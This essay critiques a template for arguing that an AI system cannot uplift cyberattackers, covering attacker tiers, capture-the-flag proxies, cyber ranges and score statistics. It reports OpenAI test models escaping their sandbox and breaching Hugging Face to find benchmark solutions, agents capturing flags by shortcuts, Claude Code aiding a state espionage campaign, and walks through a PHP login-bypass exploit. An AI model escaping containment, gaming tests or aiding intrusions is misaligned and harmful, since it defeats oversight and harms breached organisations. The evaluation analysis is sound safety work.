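The strongest argument for the premise assumes that the AI system replaces the attacker's skill. If the attacker can hand over the whole job, the result is as good as the better of the attacker and the system, so f(hᵢ, a) = max(hᵢ, a). The system then uplifts tier *i* exactly when *a* is at least hᵢ₊₁. Since the h values rise from tier to tier, a system that uplifts a skilled attacker also uplifts every weaker one. Under this assumption, a system that does not uplift the weakest attackers does not uplift anyone.

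Some evidence suggests that AI systems do work partly like this. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to Bandit, a beginner-level hacking game. It automated a substantial part of a novice's work, often producing the right command at the first attempt. They conclude that such models may reduce the expertise attackers need. This evidence is modest because a training game is very different from a defended network and GPT-4o is now an old model. A biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), compared novices who had access to several language models with novices who had only the internet, as they worked on computer-based biosecurity tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with the models did substantially better, and on several benchmarks they beat experts.

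The same study also gives a reason to doubt the premise. The novices with language models often did worse than the models working alone, so f(hᵢ, a) fell below *a*. Inexperienced users failed to draw out what the models could already do, and a more skilled user might have lost less. Goemans and colleagues make a similar point about hacking when they discuss test set-ups. A technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the system that is more capable than the attacker chatting with the system directly. They also expect that states may have private collections of vulnerabilities on which to fine-tune it, so both kinds of help go first to attackers who are already strong.

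The premise can fail even if every attacker gets the same help, because the levels may not be evenly spaced. In this invented example, the system adds 12 points to every attacker's score.

| Attacker | Unaided | With the system | Next tier's unaided score | Uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Non-Expert | 10 | 22 | 30 | No |
| Cybersecurity Apprentice | 30 | 42 | 60 | No |
| Cybersecurity Practitioner | 60 | 72 | 70 | Yes |

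A developer who tested only the Technical Non-Expert would report no uplift, and would be wrong to infer the same for the other tiers. Nobody knows how large the real gaps between tiers are.

How much this matters depends on how weak the system is. If it adds almost nothing to anyone, it could provide uplift only where the gap to the next skill level is extremely small, and testing the easiest cases is probably enough. The closer the Technical Non-Expert comes to the apprentice's score, the more the argument depends on a premise with little support, so the Institute's warning about results close to the thresholds applies especially here. The obvious remedy is to add the premise to the diagram as a side-claim and test it by running at least one risk model with a practitioner as the attacker. If the weaker attacker gains nothing and the practitioner gains a lot, the easiest cases do not represent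 the rest.

### Who vouches for the list

The template already has a side-claim for this step, C3.x, that the selection of risk models is adequate. The evidence for it, E3.1, is either a reference to risk modelling by authoritative third parties or outside validation of the developer's own modelling. Goemans and colleagues had advice from the UK institute but took most of their scenarios from the report by Nevo and colleagues on how to stop attackers from stealing AI models. A list made for that purpose may not suit attacks on hospitals or water companies.

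According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), most developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards, although international risk management guidelines call for one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one such method from safety engineering. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control could go wrong. Goemans and colleagues suggest using STPA to check that a full safety case has found all the major kinds of danger, but not to build the list of cyber risk models, where it seems at least as useful.

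A checklist by Barrett and colleagues shows what an unsystematic list can miss. It advises developers to consider insiders, organised groups, and attackers with little skill but a lot of persistence. The template's tiers handle two of these poorly. The template gives a disgruntled worker as an example of a Non-Technical Novice, but that tier ignores the passwords and network access the worker may already have. A patient amateur who spends a year on one target fits no tier, because the lowest tiers get several weeks. The checklist also suggests including at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing. E3.1 works against this, because authoritative published work mostly covers threats that experts already discuss.

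Goemans and colleagues concede that a developer often cannot tell whether it has identified every relevant risk model, and they call dealing with such uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. C3.x also combines two questions that need different experts. The first is whether the list is complete, which someone who knows the threat landscape can judge. The second is whether failure on the easy entries predicts failure on the hard ones, which depends on how people of different skill use AI systems. An outside reviewer could approve the list without considering the second question.

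D3.1, the defeater for this step, is that governments may keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons, so a developer would not know to include them in its list. The suggested remedy is to work with the government, particularly national cybersecurity authorities. Officials could probably tell a developer that an entry is missing without describing the method, or run the relevant test themselves. The developer would then have to cite a result it could neither publish nor fully check. This seems tolerable for a regulator with the necessary clearance, but outside reviewers would have to take the claim on trust.

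Barrett and colleagues' simulated experts judged D3.1 about 69% likely to hold. That figure is of little use because they gave seven of the template's eight defeaters scores between 62% and 73%.

How serious D3.1 is depends largely on the premise about weaker attackers. Secret methods belong mostly to well-funded states. If AI systems help these states only after they help weaker attackers, a developer can ignore secret methods until the system starts helping amateurs. If states can benefit first, the scenarios missing from the list may be the ones in which the system is already useful. A state could also supply the secret method and have the system carry out the work, so the system would not need to know the method already.

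### Skilled attackers who save labour: GTG-1002

The template counts only a rise in tier, so it leaves out larger-scale attacks and attacks by AI systems acting alone. Goemans and colleagues considered autonomous attacks speculative in 2024, but attacks of both kinds have happened since.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected that September. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to its report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a handful of key decisions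 in each operation. It also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

The template's grid includes a scenario that fits this campaign, in which a nation state discovers and exploits vulnerabilities, mostly in soft targets. The campaign would still not have counted, for two reasons. First, a developer who tested only the easiest risk models would not have tested the nation-state tiers. Second, the group already knew how to run such operations and gained mainly labour from Claude, so C2.1 could have been true of Claude on the day the campaign began. If the group belonged to the top tier, uplift was impossible by definition. If it belonged to the tier below, the developer would have to show that Claude raised it to the level of states that spend up to a billion dollars on an operation.

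A more generous reading is possible because the tiers also differ in money and time. If an AI system lets a small team do what only a large, well-funded one could previously do, the small team has arguably reached the equivalent of a higher tier. Barrett and colleagues warn about this kind of ambiguity. Their checklist includes a case where a developer notices that "uplift" has a stricter meaning high in the argument than in the claims below it. A developer who adopted the generous reading would have to measure cost and working time as well as success at tasks.

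Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report left out the technical traces other defenders would need to check the account, and said existing defences would probably catch the widely available tools the group used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get work out of these models that nobody else could. The low success rate and Claude's fabrications also count against the more dramatic accounts. Outsiders cannot check the figure of 80 to 90%, and Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models. If the sceptics are right, Claude removed some of the drudgery from an otherwise ordinary campaign. The template does not count that kind of benefit, but a developer should want to know how large it was.

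The campaign shows that a strong attacker found the system useful, but not whether weaker attackers already had, so it does not refute the premise that weaker attackers get help first.

### An attack with no attacker: Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. In the announcement, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the company described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but it did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark after reducing the models' tendency to refuse such work. The models broke out of the test environment,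 reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's production database, looking for the benchmark's solutions. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

None of the template's risk models covers this. The template lists the harm vector, and the target was probably soft, but the scenario lacks a threat actor. The models did not start hacking unprompted, since OpenAI's testers had asked them to pursue advanced exploits. But the testers had not chosen the victim, and they were experts who needed no uplift.

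The incident also falls outside the template because one of the two models was unreleased, and the template covers only the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues had criticised this restriction a few months earlier, arguing that a safety case should cover a system from the start of its development until its retirement. The gap is worse for an inability argument, because its evidence comes from tests in which the developer removes safeguards and tries to draw out the system's full hacking ability. For a sufficiently capable system, these tests are themselves hazardous, and the template has no risk model for them.

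Many commentators thought the incident revealed more about OpenAI than about AI. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, includes the views of Martin Boone, a security researcher, and Jake Williams, another security specialist. Boone called the incident apparent human error and would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Williams called it a huge failure of control by OpenAI. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that OpenAI publicises the danger of its products to signal their power to investors and regulators. In October the journalist Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking"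 but had followed a logical path to an outside server because OpenAI had not properly restricted them.

These are good reasons to distrust talk of models "going rogue", but weaker reasons to treat the incident as irrelevant to a safety case. Poor containment explains how the models got out, but they then needed real hacking ability to get into another company's systems. Thickstun himself said that language models are getting quite good at identifying security vulnerabilities and will improve further. If human error was the main cause, developers have one more reason to list the scenario, since people will make such errors again.

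Capability tests gave better warning of this attack than lists of attackers could have. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry (2026) reports that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led the organisation's researchers to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack of this kind. A developer who applied the template to GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have found that it exceeded the thresholds, so the inability argument would have failed even though the scenario was missing. For a system nearer the thresholds, the missing scenario could change the conclusion, because the system might do well by itself even if a data analyst using it scored low.

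To cover an AI system acting alone, the developer would need a different kind of claim, for example that the system, without human help, cannot attack soft targets as effectively as a Cybersecurity Apprentice. Adding the system to the list of threat actors would not be enough, because a system without a user has no starting tier from which to rise. The template's fully automated tests could provide evidence for a claim like this, which the developer would have to establish before running tests in any environment from which the system might reach the internet.

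## Using capture-the-flag tasks to stand in for real attacks

C3.1 is the claim that the system does not uplift a Technical Non-Expert attacking critical national infrastructure. A developer cannot test this by having, say, a data analyst attack a real power company. In step A3, the developer therefore replaces C3.1 with C4.1 and C4.2, which apply the same claim to two suites of tasks that are safe to run, one for vulnerability discovery and one for vulnerability exploitation. Both suites consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which a player hunts for a hidden string called the flag.

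Goemans and colleagues chose CTF tasks because a program can grade them instantly and because designers can write them for many skills and levels of difficulty. The discovery suite's tasks get harder, from finding catalogued flaws to finding new ones that existing tools miss, but the exploitation suite has no similar progression. Goemans and colleagues write only that it measures "initial proficiency" in exploitation techniques, including attacks on websites and operating systems. A developer could therefore fill it with tasks as easy as running a ready-made exploit or as hard as writing a new one.

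Using the task suites to stand in for the real attack depends on side-claim C4.x, that the tasks and pass marks are adequate. C4.x depends on C5.1 (the tasks are good stand-ins), C5.2 (the pass marks are right) and C5.x (nothing else about the tasks matters).

### One task from start to finish

Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing on existing collections such as Cybench. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, assembled 40 tasks from four recent professional-level competitions. One of them, MOTP (short for "multiple one-time password"), is a website login that asks for one-time codes as well as a password. An AI agent solves it as follows:

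1. The agent receives the address of the server, an instruction to capture the flag, and a copy of the website's source code. The copy contains a dummy flag, so reading it is not enough.
2. In the file that handles logins, the agent finds the username and password, which are both "admin".
3. In another file, it finds that the website compares the submitted codes with the correct ones using a loose form of "equals". In the programming language PHP, this operator converts values of different types before comparing them, so the logical value "true" counts as equal to any ordinary code.
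4. The agent logs in with the leaked password and sends "true" in place of the codes. The server accepts this and returns the real flag.
5. A program compares the agent's answer with the flag and awards 1 or 0.

Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into subtasks, which are questions about intermediate steps. For MOTP they ask which file contains the password, which file contains the flaw in the code check, which operator is at fault, what kind of value gets past it, and finally what the flag is. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o could not name the file with the flaw but answered the other four questions, including the last. The question about the operator named the file, which probably helped.

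In a real attack on a power company, the data analyst would not normally have the source code, would not know whether the login had a flaw, and would have to get past the company's security staff. MOTP is much easier in these respects, which is an advantage for an inability argument.

### What a failed test can prove

The inability argument is that the system could not help the analyst because it fails the tasks. This follows only if every system that could help the analyst would also pass the tasks. A single system that could help but fails them is a counterexample, even if every other system fits the rule.

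Goemans and colleagues correctly explain under C4.x that the tasks are adequate if failing them implies that the attack scenario is of no concern. But they ask for weaker support than this condition requires. They define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance *correlates* with the real capability, and they would accept C5.1 if the tasks resemble the necessary steps of the attack or otherwise strongly predict success at it.

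In an invented example, a developer tries two suites of capture-the-flag tasks on the same 100 AI systems, 50 of which could help the analyst in a real attack.

| | Hard suite: pass | Hard suite: fail | Easy suite: pass | Easy suite: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 systems that could help | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 systems that could not help | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The correlation between passing and being able to help an attacker is about 0.65 for both suites. But 20 of the 70 systems that fail the hard suite could help an attacker, so a developer who concluded from a failure that a system was harmless would be wrong 29% of the time. None of the 30 systems that fail the easy suite could help, though the easy suite gives false alarms for 20 harmless systems.

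The hard suite also meets the template's condition about predicting success, because every system that passes it could help in a real attack. But the developer needs failure on the tasks to predict failure in a real attack, and the hard suite does this badly. Correlation treats the two kinds of error alike, although they harm different people. A false alarm makes the developer pay for unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, while false reassurance exposes the power company and its customers to an attack. A developer who can't get the difficulty exactly right should therefore prefer tasks that are too easy.

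A task can also be too hard because it requires a skill that attackers don't need. The hardest task in Cybench, Robust CBC, took the fastest human team 24 hours and 54 minutes and requires several insights about cryptography. A system that fails it might still help someone break into an office network with a stolen password.

The template's other way to support C5.1 is to show that the tasks resemble the *necessary* steps of the attack, which suits an inability argument better. If an attacker cannot avoid a step and the system is no help with it, the system has probably not made the attack possible. But discovering a vulnerability is often not necessary, because an attacker can look up a published flaw in software that the target has not updated. A system that fails the discovery suite could still help by exploiting that flaw. Goemans and colleagues write that the tasks are adequate if failure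 "in either task suite" removes the concern. Because this phrase is ambiguous, a developer should read it as requiring failure on both suites.

### How the choice of tasks can mislead

Defeater D5.1 is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the system does badly. Results on Cybench show how much that choice could change the score. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024 and recorded how long the first human team had taken to solve each task. Working without hints, the models' agents had some success on 73% of the tasks that people had first solved within 11 minutes, but on none of the tasks that had taken longer. A developer who had used only those harder tasks would have reported a score of zero for all eight models, and could truthfully have described the tasks as recent and professional-level.

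Barrett and colleagues point out that developers building a safety case for their own system want a particular answer, and that confirmation bias could lead even honest developers to choose tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous ability. Their checklist gives the example of a developer who notices that their first task was particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

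D5.2 is that total scores may not represent the full breadth of the system's ability. Suppose a suite has ten tasks in each of four areas: websites, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and forensics. An apprentice solves five in each area and scores 50%. The system solves all ten website tasks but only two in each of the other areas, and scores 40%. It is below the apprentice overall but much better at attacking websites, which may be all the analyst needs. Separate pass marks for each skill would fix this example but would not catch abilities that reinforce each other, which Goemans and colleagues also mention. For example, a system that can try out an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, so it may do better at a whole attack than you would expect from its separate scores for discovery and exploitation.

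C5.x, which the template leaves without evidence, is doubtful. Besides the choice of tasks and the pass marks, a developer would need to know:

- **Whether the tasks work.** Zhang and colleagues found that many public challenges are impossible to set up or solve, so they wrote a solution script for every task and checked it automatically. A broken task lowers the score in the same way as a hard one, so it produces false reassurance.
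- **Whether the system has seen the answers.** Competitors publish their solutions, which can end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 beat the median human score in a competition's 2022 finals but did not score a single point in the 2023 finals, held after its training data ended. Leaked answers raise the score and so produce false alarms.
- **Whether a flag shows real hacking.** *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) is an analysis of agents' step-by-step records that separates genuine solutions from shortcuts. In the median across six models, agents recovered the flag in 36% of Cybench runs, and only 62% of those recoveries were genuine. Agents reached the exploitation stage in 89% of the genuine solutions but in only 42% of the shortcuts. Shortcuts also produce false alarms.

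A developer could defend C5.x by reading C5.1 so broadly that "adequate tasks" covers all of this. C5.x would then be almost trivially true, but C5.1 would need much more evidence than a comparison of the tasks with the steps of an attack.

### From single tasks to whole networks

Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTF tasks can be effective proxies for real hacking, but concede that each task usually demonstrates a single skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that a well-structured series of tasks can simulate a chain of attacks. Cybench shows that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, but it does not show that models' scores predict success in real attacks.

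The AI Security Institute (AISI) was already looking for more realistic tests. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) complained that most CTF tasks involve only Linux servers, although corporate networks also run Windows and other systems. The networks are flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few false trails and rarely any defensive monitoring. Much of the difficulty of real attacks comes from tedious exploration, which competition designers leave out because it would bore players. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines that an agent must work through.

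AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's April 2026 tests of Anthropic's model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

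The easier CTF tasks did not show how much the models differed. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, but that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use CTF scores to judge how dangerous a strong system is, but little for an inability argument, because all four models would have failed to show inability.

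AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can do well on CTF tasks and worse on a range. AISI tested two models whose parameters anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks testing specific skills, with 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level, but on the range "The Last Ones" it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

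AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Even a model that is good at every step could stall for the second reason. An agent that succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could not retry would finish a 32-step attack in only about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). Real agents can retry, so the true effect is smaller.

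Tests with real software vulnerabilities showed a similar decline. *PACEbench* (2025) used publicly catalogued flaws and made their surroundings more realistic by adding harmless machines, chaining several targets together, and adding defences. It reports low overall scores, such as 0.185 for GPT-5-mini and 0.122 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless machines alone made agents much worse at finding the right target. In one chained challenge, agents broke into the outermost server but failed to move further into the network. *PACEbench* concluded that the models of the time did not pose a significant threat in autonomous exploitation. The 2026 range results have superseded that conclusion, but the drop from single flaws to chains is still informative.

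All these results support the template's use of CTF tasks. Where isolated tasks are easier than whole attacks, a system that can't solve them is unlikely to carry out a whole attack alone. The errors are mostly false alarms, in which a system solves the tasks but couldn't carry out the attack, and an inability argument can tolerate those.

### Systems that fail but could still help

The opposite error would occur if a system failed the CTF suites but gave an attacker real help. None of the studies above includes a model that did badly on CTF tasks and well on a range. This is somewhat reassuring, but ranges are expensive to build and AISI mostly uses them to study strong models, so there were few chances to find such a model.

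The more likely danger is a system that can do only part of a task. C3.1 is about helping a person, and a person can do the parts that the system cannot. In Cybench, OpenAI's o1-preview captured the flag in only 10% of the tasks without hints, but it answered 46.8% of the subtask questions, a difference that pass-or-fail grading hides. The subtask score somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the questions steer it towards the solution, but a competent human partner might steer it too. An attacker who knew roughly what to ask could have got substantial help from a system that a developer had recorded as failing nine tasks out of ten.

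Moving to ranges would make this problem worse if developers counted only finished attacks. Opus 4.6 would score zero on "The Last Ones", even though it completed half the steps on average. An attacker who could complete the remaining steps would find it very useful. A developer who uses a range to argue for inability should at least report how many steps the system completed and which ones.

Human difficulty can also be a poor guide to what a system finds hard. *PACEbench* found that agents solved certain real vulnerabilities that were difficult for human practitioners. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the related point that the best agents are much better at some skills than others, and are generally stronger at small generative tasks than at large analytic ones. Tasks chosen as a fair test of a human apprentice may therefore miss the areas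 where the system is already better than an apprentice. The same article calls for benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack and are built from records of real attacks. The template's two suites cover only discovery and exploitation, so other risk models would have to cover stages such as moving through a network or avoiding detection.

There is also some evidence that AI systems can chain steps together outside simulations. In an experiment that AISI describes, a frontier model found a weakness in a cloud system's configuration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting the weakness took five techniques in sequence, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. Because the model was a strong one, the experiment does not show that CTF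 tasks give false reassurance, but a suite of isolated tasks would not have tested the ability to combine the steps.

### How quickly a suite becomes too easy

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate the length of task that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed actual experts on over a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, a figure AISI limits to tasks similar to those in its suite. C4.x requires a developer to go beyond such tasks and draw conclusions about a real attack.

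AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Institute had estimated 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that an independent Lyptus Research study involving ten professional security experts found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

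The figures become unreliable for the most capable models because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI now says that some of the latest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure.

If the length of task that the leading models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow from 16 minutes to about two hours in 14 months. Every new model could soon pass a suite that separated weak systems from dangerous ones when a developer chose it. That suite would still give no false reassurance, but replacing it creates a risk. AISI needs harder tests to compare the strongest models, because a test that they all pass can't distinguish them. If a developer used those harder tests to argue for inability, the error would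 change from false alarms to false reassurance. It would be safer to keep the old tasks and treat a pass on them as a reason to give up the inability argument.

Even a small change to a model can matter. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a range focused on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. Of AISI's tests, this range is the closest to the template's power company. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

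AISI's ranges are easier than a well-run company's network. They have no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It plans to add monitoring and real-time responses, which would make the ranges more realistic. For the inability argument, however, a well-defended power company is only one possible target, and an agent's failure against strong defences would show little about whether it could attack weaker targets.

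### Checking the tasks

Goemans and colleagues propose three remedies for doubts about the tasks. The first is external validation, in which outsiders review the developer's selection. This deals directly with D5.1 if the reviewers see the tasks the developer rejected as well as those it kept. The developer could also easily finalize the suite before anyone runs the system on it. Reviewers can spot skills that an average score hides, but they are no better placed than the developer to know whether a system that fails the suite could still help real attackers.

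Another suggestion is to follow a task standard, such as the one Goemans and colleagues cite from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It is a common format that lets different organisations run the same tasks, which would help an outsider rerun the developer's tests and find broken ones. It would not make the tasks resemble an attack on a power company, since a badly chosen task can follow the format perfectly.

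Prediction tests come closest to checking C4.x itself. Someone uses the test results to forecast how the system will do under untried conditions, and the testers then try those conditions. AISI's work on GLM-5.2 is an informal example. From the narrow tasks, a forecaster would have expected the model to do about as well as Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones". It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so the forecast would have been too high, which is the safer kind of mistake for an inability argument.

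A developer would need many such forecasts before relying on them, and most of them should cover systems that fail the suites, since the template would be used for those systems. The developer would check the forecast that such a system gives an analyst no significant help on a realistic network, including help with individual steps. AISI had only two ranges in its May tests, and both begin after the attacker has got in, so they cannot test the first part of the data analyst's attack, getting into the power company's network.

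## Score thresholds, human baselines and expert judgment

After choosing its tasks, a developer needs to set a score threshold, and C5.2 is the claim that this threshold is in the right place. The template's example sets it at the score a Cybersecurity Apprentice, typically someone with one to three years of professional experience, would reach without the AI system. Goemans and colleagues consider a threshold adequate if it separates levels of performance that match how useful the system would be to different attackers. To set it, a developer has to know how well people in each tier perform with only internet search to help them.

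### Measuring what an apprentice can do

The developer could recruit several dozen apprentices, give them the same tasks as the AI system, allow internet search but no AI, and count the flags each person captures in a fixed time. It should do the same with Technical Non-Experts, such as data analysts. If both groups score about the same, the developer can't use the suite to show that anyone has moved from one tier to the other.

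The developer then has to turn many people's scores into one threshold. Suppose apprentices complete between 5 and 20 of 40 tasks, with an average of 12. If the threshold is the average, a data analyst who completes 9 tasks with the system's help falls below it, despite already matching some apprentices. A threshold near the bottom of the apprentices' range would be safer, but the template doesn't specify which point to use.

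Goemans and colleagues concede that people in a study may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers. They also write that a lack of reliable data on how much AI helps people makes an inability case less credible. The difference between participants and attackers is more serious when it raises the score threshold than when it lowers it. Apprentices who try less hard than criminals would lower the threshold, which only makes false alarms more likely. But if the developer recruits keen competition players, or if some participants secretly use a chatbot, the threshold rises and a dangerous system may pass.

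Most existing data on human performance come from the wrong people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that Cybench's solving times are those of the fastest team rather than the average one, and that some tasks take long because they are tedious rather than difficult. AISI's timings come from experts, and it has only a few for its six longest tasks. It uses experts' estimates for the tasks it has not timed, and says these could be too high or too low.

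UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the best models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from under 9% in late 2023. The Institute assigns tasks to this level by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. Real apprentices might solve 40% of the tasks or 90%, so the 50% figure doesn't show whether the models had reached an apprentice's score. The Institute also equates this level with less than a year of experience, which is below the template's range.

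Competitions provide human scores, but their entrants do not represent any single skill tier. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an event for which 403 teams registered, but only 158 solved any task. The best AI team was in the top 5% of all registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved something. A developer who used such an event as a baseline would have to decide whether the other 245 teams tried and failed or never really took part. Some of the human teams that kept pace with the AI agents credited their years of competition experience. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared twelve autonomous agent teams with the ten best human teams, and the strongest agent would have come second. A top-ten team is a far higher standard than an apprentice, and a system could fall far short of that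 standard and still be dangerous.

### Nine tasks out of forty

Even a perfectly chosen mark can mislead if the suite is small. Suppose the apprentices average 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, and the system solves 9, or 22.5%. The developer can truthfully report that the system "did not score higher" than the apprentices. Whether the system is actually worse at hacking is less clear, because 40 tasks are only a sample of the tasks the developer could have chosen. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

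[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.225 and n = 40, the result is 0.249 ± 0.126, or about 12% to 38%. The apprentices' 30% lies well inside this range.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of a misleading result. A system able to solve 30% of all such tasks, the same share as the apprentices, would still score 9 or fewer in about 20% of tests. A system able to solve 35% would score 12 or fewer in about 31% of tests, and each time the developer would report that it had not scored higher than the apprentices.

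A developer could build a larger suite or require the system's whole interval to lie below the apprentices' average.

| Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval | Entirely below 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 12.3–37.5% | No |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 7.1–29.1% | Yes |
| 36 of 160 | 22.5% | 16.7–29.6% | Yes, barely |
| 90 of 400 | 22.5% | 18.7–26.8% | Yes |

With 40 tasks, the margin lowers the highest passing score from 12 to 6. A system as good as the apprentices would then pass only about 2% of the time. But a system whose true ability is 22.5%, clearly worse than an apprentice's, would fail about 83% of the time. With 160 tasks, an observed score of 22.5% would be just low enough to pass, but someone would have to write, check and baseline the 120 extra tasks.

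Running the same 40 tasks repeatedly is easier than adding new ones, and UK AISI usually runs each task ten times per model. This reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky attempts, but it doesn't help if the 40 tasks happen to miss the system's strengths.

The apprentices' average is uncertain too. If 20 apprentices took part and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 tasks, the 95% interval for their average would run from about 9.7 to 14.3 tasks, or 24% to 36%. The system's 9 tasks would be just below that range. Because the apprentices and the system attempt the same tasks, a developer could compare them task by task, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing two averages. The template does not ask developers to report the uncertainty in the apprentices' average or to make a task-by-task comparison.

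### A person and a system together

Even a larger suite would not directly test C3.1, the claim that the system cannot uplift a Technical Non-Expert attacking critical national infrastructure. In an automated test, the developer compares the system's score with an apprentice's, but the relevant score for C3.1 is the one the non-expert reaches with the system's help. The system's own score can substitute for that one only if the non-expert adds nothing.

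Suppose the data analyst can solve 6 of the 40 tasks without help and the system can solve 9, with 2 tasks in common. Both scores are below the apprentices' 12, but together they can solve 6 + 9 − 2 = 13. This assumes only that the analyst tries each task first and hands it over when stuck. Working together on a task could add more. The system might find a flaw in a website and then waste its remaining attempts on a server that has stopped responding, while the analyst, who knows nothing about exploits, could notice this and restart the server.

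A person can also lower the system's score, as the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* often did. An analyst might misread a correct answer or give up too early, and the pair would then score below the system's 9. The developer therefore has to measure the combined score, because it can't be calculated from the two separate scores.

A human uplift experiment measures this by having non-experts work on the tasks with the system. The biology study is a useful model because it compared four groups: novices without AI, novices with AI, the AI systems alone, and human experts. For C3.1, a developer would replace the experts with apprentices. Comparing the assisted non-experts with the apprentices would then test the claim directly, and the other two groups would show whether a high assisted score came from the system alone or from the non-experts and the system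 working together.

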